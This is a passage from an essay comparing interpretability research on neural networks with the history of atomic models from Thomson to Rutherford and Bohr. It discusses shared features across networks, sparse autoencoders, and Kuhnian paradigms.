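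The post also imagines researchers who come across entropy, a physical measure of disorder, without knowing the concept. They notice that it rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and conclude that it must represent several unrelated things. Researchers who found a feature like that in a network could read its value perfectly and still misunderstand it. Full access to a tiny XOR network likewise failed to rule out thousands of explanations.

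Physicists had an advantage because atoms of an element are alike, apart from differences between isotopes, so Balmer in Basel could use the measurements of hydrogen's spectral lines that Ångström had made in Uppsala. Copies of a single network are just as uniform, so anyone who downloads InceptionV1 will find the same car-detecting neuron in the same place. But separately trained networks can differ inside, even when they do the same simple task perfectly.

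How much this matters depends on what different networks have in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons that detect curves in several image networks, and suspected that similar features form in most of them. If they do, researchers might one day compile a "periodic table of visual features"; otherwise, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Developers have since kept replacing their models at least that often, so an explanation that holds for only one model soon goes out of date. Thomson's case makes the problem look easier than it is, because gold atoms did not change while physicists were studying them.

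The explanation physicists were looking for also turned out to be short. The same few principles of quantum mechanics apply to every atom, whereas a network trained on a large part of the internet may contain millions of separate rules with no compact summary. In that case, a rough explanation might be the best anyone can get. Errors would then be harder to recognise, because there would be no better explanation to compare it with. Thomson's failure to explain spectra counted heavily against him only once a rival theory succeeded.

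A network can develop simple internal structure when its data has simple structure. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reproduce measurements of atomic nuclei and found representations that resemble concepts physicists had already worked out. But the network that predicted planetary orbits showed no sign of Newton's law, so researchers have to check each case.

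The two fields also lack different pieces of the explanation. Thomson knew how atoms behave and had to guess what they contain. Interpretability researchers know every part of a network and the arithmetic connecting them, but lack a description of what the parts do together. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the weights as its binary code. Thomson could propose a sphere of positive charge that did not exist, whereas researchers cannot invent a weight in this way. They can make a corresponding mistake by grouping real activations into a feature or a persona that the network does not use.

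Finally, developers routinely change networks in response to measurements, whereas Geiger and Marsden's measurements did not change the gold. If developers retrain a model until a test stops finding a fault, they may have removed the fault or only made it undetectable by that test. A good test result can therefore be weaker evidence about a network than about an atom. Training might also make networks easier to examine. Olah and colleagues hoped that it could produce networks without neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers would then have to check that the more selective neurons produced the network's behaviour.

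### Comparisons from within the field

No published work appears to use Thomson's atom as a lesson for interpretability. The nearest comparison is in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, where Olah and Jermyn say that the discovery of spectral lines was a qualitative result that "only really became quantitative" with Bohr. This is wrong, since Balmer had published his formula for hydrogen's spectral lines 28 years earlier.

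Their main argument doesn't depend on that example. They think researchers in a young field often don't know which hypotheses to consider, just as a nineteenth-century physicist explaining the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. They therefore distrust summary scores and prefer to look at the data in detail. In their own work, the scores for a change to a method for finding features looked promising until they inspected the features. Crowther's steady ratios misled him in much the same way.

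Biology provides more hopeful comparisons. Olah and colleagues compare their work to the microscope, which led to the discovery of cells and eventually to a new science. They also cite Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was "horribly wrong". For Olah and colleagues, this shows the value of stating bold claims clearly even if some turn out to be false. But the microscope is as selective an example as Thomson's atom. It supports looking at smaller parts because that worked in biology, whereas the gas laws worked long before anyone could study molecules.

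The same essay compares interpretability to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a science without a paradigm, in which researchers do not yet agree on what to study or how to judge results. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* disagrees because the field took its main ideas and methods from neuroscience, including the practice of disabling a part to see what it does, but it concedes that this is partly a matter of perspective. More usefully, it observes that sparse autoencoders have entered what Kuhn called a crisis. Small autoencoders miss features, large ones split a feature into several, and researchers have no agreed definition of a feature to decide which is right. Many researchers still use them while looking for something better, much as physicists did with Thomson's model after 1906.

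A survey cited by Williams and colleagues compares the shift from studying neural networks' outputs to studying their internals with psychology's shift from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. These philosophers consider the contrast misleading, because researchers judge most interventions by their effect on outputs, and because unusual errors can help to identify the algorithm that produced them. Rutherford's discovery of the nucleus supports their view, since he never saw inside an atom and inferred the nucleus from the angles at which particles came out.

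Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study organisms, cells and molecules without deciding that only one of these is real, and the best level depends on what they want to explain. The comparison with Thomson could mislead here, because there was one right answer about where an atom's positive charge is. *Evaluating Explanations* similarly distinguishes physics, which looks for general laws, from biology, which often describes particular cases, and expresses the hope that interpretability will find more principles like those of physics. Someone who uses the atom as a guide to neural networks is already assuming that such principles exist.

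*Position*, a 2026 paper on the study of training, proposes making AI research something we can judge by Kuhn's standards for a good theory, which include accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Thomson's model would do rather well on several of these. It used a few assumptions to connect chemistry, radioactivity and the scattering of particles, and it led to the experiments and calculations from which Rutherford built its replacement. But it put the positive charge in the wrong place, so a theory can have these merits and still get the underlying structure wrong.
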